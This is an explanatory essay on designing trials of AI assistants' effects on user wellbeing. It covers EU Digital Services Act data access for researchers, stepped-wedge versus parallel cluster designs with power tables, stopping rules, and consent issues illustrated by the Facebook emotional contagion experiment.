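European researchers may soon depend less on a company's goodwill for usage data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses, including to users' mental wellbeing (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It must also pay for independent audits each year, though companies select their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

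Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows "vetted researchers" to request a platform's non-public data. They must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list serious harm to mental wellbeing among the risks researchers may study. A national regulator (Ireland's, for ChatGPT) normally has 80 working days to decide on a request. A company can't automatically refuse on commercial grounds, but the regulator may require extra security.

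Few researchers have got data this way so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later they learned that they had failed five of seven criteria, including proof that they worked at universities, because their documents were in the wrong language. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers from the start.

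Reports from September 2026 conflict on whether anyone has obtained non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which the speaker said regulators had approved no applications for such data. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says AlgorithmWatch was already using this access to study Google's AI summaries.

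Even with approval, the law would cover only part of what a wellbeing trial needs. ChatGPT qualified because of its search function, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the rules also apply to ordinary chats, where people look for company or advice. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated. Researchers therefore could not rely on the law to measure how much people in waiting towns use rival chatbots that have not been designated.

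Article 40 also does not let researchers delay or randomise a release. The most valuable records to request may therefore be those of a company's own A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product. Bruns notes that researchers have asked for these records. If OpenAI had tested a memory feature on half of its accounts, outsiders could compare how late at night the two halves used ChatGPT. They could compare how lonely the users felt only if OpenAI had also surveyed them.

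### The dispute over exposing everybody

The usual ethical argument for a stepped wedge is that everyone eventually gets the intervention. Brown and Lilford consider the design particularly relevant when an intervention will probably do more good than harm, or when it can't reach everyone at once.

Kotz, Spigt and colleagues argued the opposite in a 2012 paper whose title says the design "cannot be recommended". They objected that a stepped wedge exposes every cluster to the intervention before anyone knows whether it works, and that it takes longer than a parallel trial.

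Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, reply that a stepped wedge doesn't necessarily expose more people. A parallel trial may need more than twice as many clusters for the same power, so its intervention arm alone can have as many clusters as an entire stepped-wedge trial. And if researchers survey new people each time, only half of them have the intervention when they answer.

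Whether this reply works depends on how many surveys the parallel trial includes. The next table shows how many regions each design needs to detect the same effect of 0.047 SD, assuming that the effect is constant. It is based on the 24-region trial from the last section, with 500 respondents per region each quarter, an ICC of 0.01 and a CAC of 0.8.

| Design | Regions needed | Regions with the assistant by the last survey |
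|---|---|---|
| Stepped wedge, seven quarterly surveys | 24 | 24 |
| Parallel, one survey after the launch | 170 | 85 |
| Parallel, one survey before and six after | 48 | 24 |
| Parallel, three surveys before and four after | 30 | 15 |

Hemming and Taljaard are right about a parallel trial with a single survey, but Kotz and colleagues' point holds if the parallel trial has three surveys before the launch. That trial would expose 15 regions rather than 24 and take as long as the stepped wedge. The drawback, if the assistant turns out to be good for people, is that the regions would wait an average of five quarters for it, compared with three and a half in the stepped wedge.

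Hemming and Taljaard say that the duration of a stepped-wedge trial depends on the number of steps and the length of each one. A parallel trial can be faster if enough clusters are available to start together. The protocol of a national Swedish trial, *Changing diagnostic criteria for gestational diabetes in Sweden*, states that its stepped-wedge design will probably take longer than a parallel trial would. Duration matters more for an AI assistant than for a diagnostic test, because the company may replace the product before the trial ends.

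Hemming and Taljaard also reject the argument that a stepped wedge is more ethical because everyone benefits in the end. They argue that if researchers already know an intervention works, they can't justify making some clusters wait, and if they don't know, a parallel trial is acceptable too. Hargreaves and colleagues agree that only equipoise, meaning uncertainty about whether an intervention is better, can justify the delay. They find the design most convincing when the main purpose of a phased rollout is to deliver the intervention's expected benefits and research is secondary.

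Kotz and colleagues' first objection is stronger when the intervention could plausibly do harm. López-del-Hoyo and colleagues defend their own stepped wedge by saying the design suits interventions with strong evidence of benefit or very little chance of harm. A general-purpose assistant meets neither condition, since the best experiment so far found that people became less lonely when they stopped using one. Hargreaves and colleagues describe a similar argument over Ebola vaccines. Some researchers wanted a stepped wedge because early trials had already tested the vaccines for safety. Others wanted to reassess safety, and warned that changes in infection rates and behaviour would make a stepped wedge hard to interpret.

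What would happen without a trial matters at least as much as the design. A stepped wedge reduces exposure if a company would otherwise switch on a feature for everyone at once, and it gives somebody a chance to stop the rollout. But if a ministry has not yet decided whether to buy an assistant, a stepped wedge commits it to buying one for every region before the results are in. A parallel trial with a waiting list seems clearly better in that case, provided the waiting regions get the assistant only if the results are acceptable.

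### When should a trial stop?

A stepped wedge has one natural safeguard, which is that a committee can cancel or postpone the next step. Its members should be independent of both the company and the ministry, and they should agree on the rules before the trial starts. They would see little at first, because few regions have the assistant. These are the figures for the same 24 regions:

| Steps completed | Regions with the assistant | Regions still waiting | Minimum detectable effect (SD) |
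|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 0.050 |

By the time the committee can reliably detect a harm of 0.05 SD, only four regions can still be protected. The committee could accept weaker evidence for a pause than researchers would need to announce a finding, because a pause only delays the rollout. Suppose it pauses if the estimate after the third step is worse than −0.03 SD. It would then pause about 10% of the time if the assistant were harmless, and about 81% of the time if the assistant lowered wellbeing by 0.05 SD.

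The rules must allow for repeated checks. If the committee applied an ordinary 5% significance test after each of five steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. A paused rollout can still produce useful data. After the third step, for example, 12 regions have the assistant and 12 do not, so researchers can keep surveying them as a parallel trial until the answer is clearer.

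Such a rule can miss slow harm. In the earlier example, the committee would see mostly benefits at first, and 16 of the 24 regions would have the assistant before any region reached its fourth quarter with it, when the harm is worst. A safer schedule would leave a year between the first step and the second.

Stopping the next step also doesn't help people who already have the assistant. The committee would have to decide whether to withdraw it, which could distress people who rely on it. Because no trial of this size can detect a rise in suicide statistically, somebody should investigate each serious incident.

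### Consent for a whole town

The main international guidance is the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012). According to the statement, it is a mistake to choose cluster randomisation to avoid asking for consent. An ethics committee may waive consent only if the research isn't feasible otherwise and the intervention and data collection pose no more than minimal risk. A mayor or head teacher can give permission for a town or school to take part, but can't consent on behalf of the people in it.

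Residents can decide for themselves whether to open an AI assistant's app, so researchers can ask for consent at that point and ask separately for consent to the survey. A waiver of consent is most defensible for anonymous health records covering the whole population. *Data-driven collaborative QUality improvement in Cardiac Rehabilitation (QUICR) to increase program completion*, an Australian trial of heart rehabilitation, obtained a waiver because asking each patient could have biased who took part. Its researchers take outcomes from records and don't contact patients.

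A waiver of consent would be hard to justify for the assistant itself. Researchers who run a trial because they suspect that assistants make people lonelier can't easily claim that the risk is minimal. The problem is worst for an assistant built into phones or office software, which people may be unable to avoid. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of trials published from 2014 to 2019, found that 85% reported obtaining consent and 7% reported a waiver or no consent. Where researchers explained why they had not obtained consent, their reasons fell short of the minimum criteria in international guidance.

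The Ottawa Statement does not give individual protection to everyone a trial affects. A woman who never uses the assistant or answers the survey is not a research participant under its definition, even if her friends stop phoning her because they use the assistant. Weijer and colleagues recommend consulting the community when a trial may substantially affect its interests, which would give her some say. The guidance may change soon. *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, a review written to inform an update, says that guidance on stepped-wedge trials may be lacking.

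Facebook's emotional contagion experiment shows what can go wrong when a company treats its terms of service as consent. The experiment covered 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Facebook's researchers showed some of them fewer cheerful posts from their friends and others fewer gloomy ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that people who saw fewer cheerful posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations.

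The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about whether people had properly consented and been able to opt out. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had not put the experiment through a full ethics review, on the grounds that Facebook had run it for its own purposes. Although the effect was tiny, people objected to a company secretly trying to change their mood. A company might respond to such objections by keeping its experiments secret, so public trials need visible consent and review from the beginning.

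Trials involving children need more safeguards than a consent button, because many countries require a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and pupils may find it hard to refuse a teacher. *Addressing Youth Mental Health Through Schools and Primary Care Clinics* (Fortuna, Porche and colleagues, 2025) describes a stepped-wedge trial of a wellness app for 13- to 22-year-olds in ten Californian schools and ten clinics. The app explains the study in text and video, and people must answer questions about it correctly to continue. They don't enter their names, and a button connects them to the emergency services.

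That app avoids the main danger of an assistant because users can't type anything into it or hold a conversation. An assistant would need tested responses to people who mention suicide and a way for them to reach human help. Anonymity also prevents researchers from contacting somebody whose survey answers are alarming.

López-del-Hoyo and colleagues interviewed candidates and excluded those with severe mental illness or suicidal tendencies. In a population trial, the same exclusion would protect researchers more than the people excluded, who could download an assistant anyway. It would also hide harm in the group most likely to be harmed. Including these people with extra safeguards seems better, as long as nobody pressures them to use the product.

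### How the alternatives compare

Hemming and Taljaard conclude that a parallel cluster trial is usually preferable when feasible. A stepped wedge tends to need fewer clusters when the ICC is high and the clusters are large. In the 24-region example, the stepped wedge gives a more precise estimate than a parallel trial with seven surveys, all after the launch, if researchers survey more than about 26 people per region each quarter. If regions barely differ, the stepped wedge needs 1.8 times as many regions as the parallel trial.

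Surveys before the launch remove most of the stepped wedge's advantage. The parallel trial with three surveys before the launch and four after it needs at most 30% more regions than the stepped wedge, however much regions differ. It also gives all four quarters of access equal weight, so it correctly estimates the average effect over a year even if the effect changes, without the larger sample that the exposure-time model requires. Hemming and Taljaard point out that organisers with limited capacity can still run a parallel trial by randomising clusters in batches, with half of each batch starting and half waiting, unless they can handle only a couple of clusters at once.

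A staircase design keeps the staggered start dates but surveys each region only shortly before and after its own start. With one survey on each side, the 24 regions would need 24,000 responses instead of 84,000 and could detect an effect of 0.064 SD. Matching the stepped wedge's sensitivity would take about 45 regions and 45,000 responses. The staircase design needs far fewer interviews, but it measures only the first quarter of access, when novelty effects may be strongest.

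In a randomised encouragement trial, everybody is free to use an assistant, and researchers offer training or a free subscription to randomly chosen people. This suits a product that anyone can download, but it works badly if the offer has little effect on how many people use it. Suppose each new user's wellbeing changes by 0.10 SD. If encouragement raises use by 10 percentage points, an individually randomised trial needs about 315,000 people. If it raises use by 40 points, about 20,000 are enough. Encouraging whole towns would also capture effects on users' friends, but would require a larger trial.

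Switching a feature on and off repeatedly is the most precise option where it is possible. If half of the 24 regions had the feature each quarter and the two halves swapped every quarter, the trial could detect an effect of 0.028 SD. But this design requires the effect to disappear when the feature is turned off. Break reminders might meet that condition, but a friendship that lapsed while the assistant had memory won't necessarily resume once the memory is turned off.

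Individual A/B tests with wellbeing surveys are the cheapest option. A company could detect a difference of 0.05 SD between two versions with about 12,600 respondents and repeat the test after each major update.

| Question | Most suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What does a rollout do when it will reach every region in stages anyway? | Stepped wedge, with some regions waiting until the last survey | Slow harm may appear after most regions have started |
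| Should a government introduce an assistant that might do harm? | Parallel cluster trial with a waiting list and several surveys before the launch | Many regions must start together, and the others wait longer |
| What happens just after an assistant arrives, if surveys are expensive? | Staircase | Misses effects that take longer to develop |
| How does starting to use an assistant affect people who could already download one? | Randomised encouragement | Needs a large change in use |
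| Does a reversible setting, such as break reminders, affect mood within days or weeks? | Switching it on and off | Lasting effects carry over into the "off" periods |
| Does one version or feature leave users better off than another? | Individual A/B test with surveys | Misses effects on non-users and of assistants as a whole |
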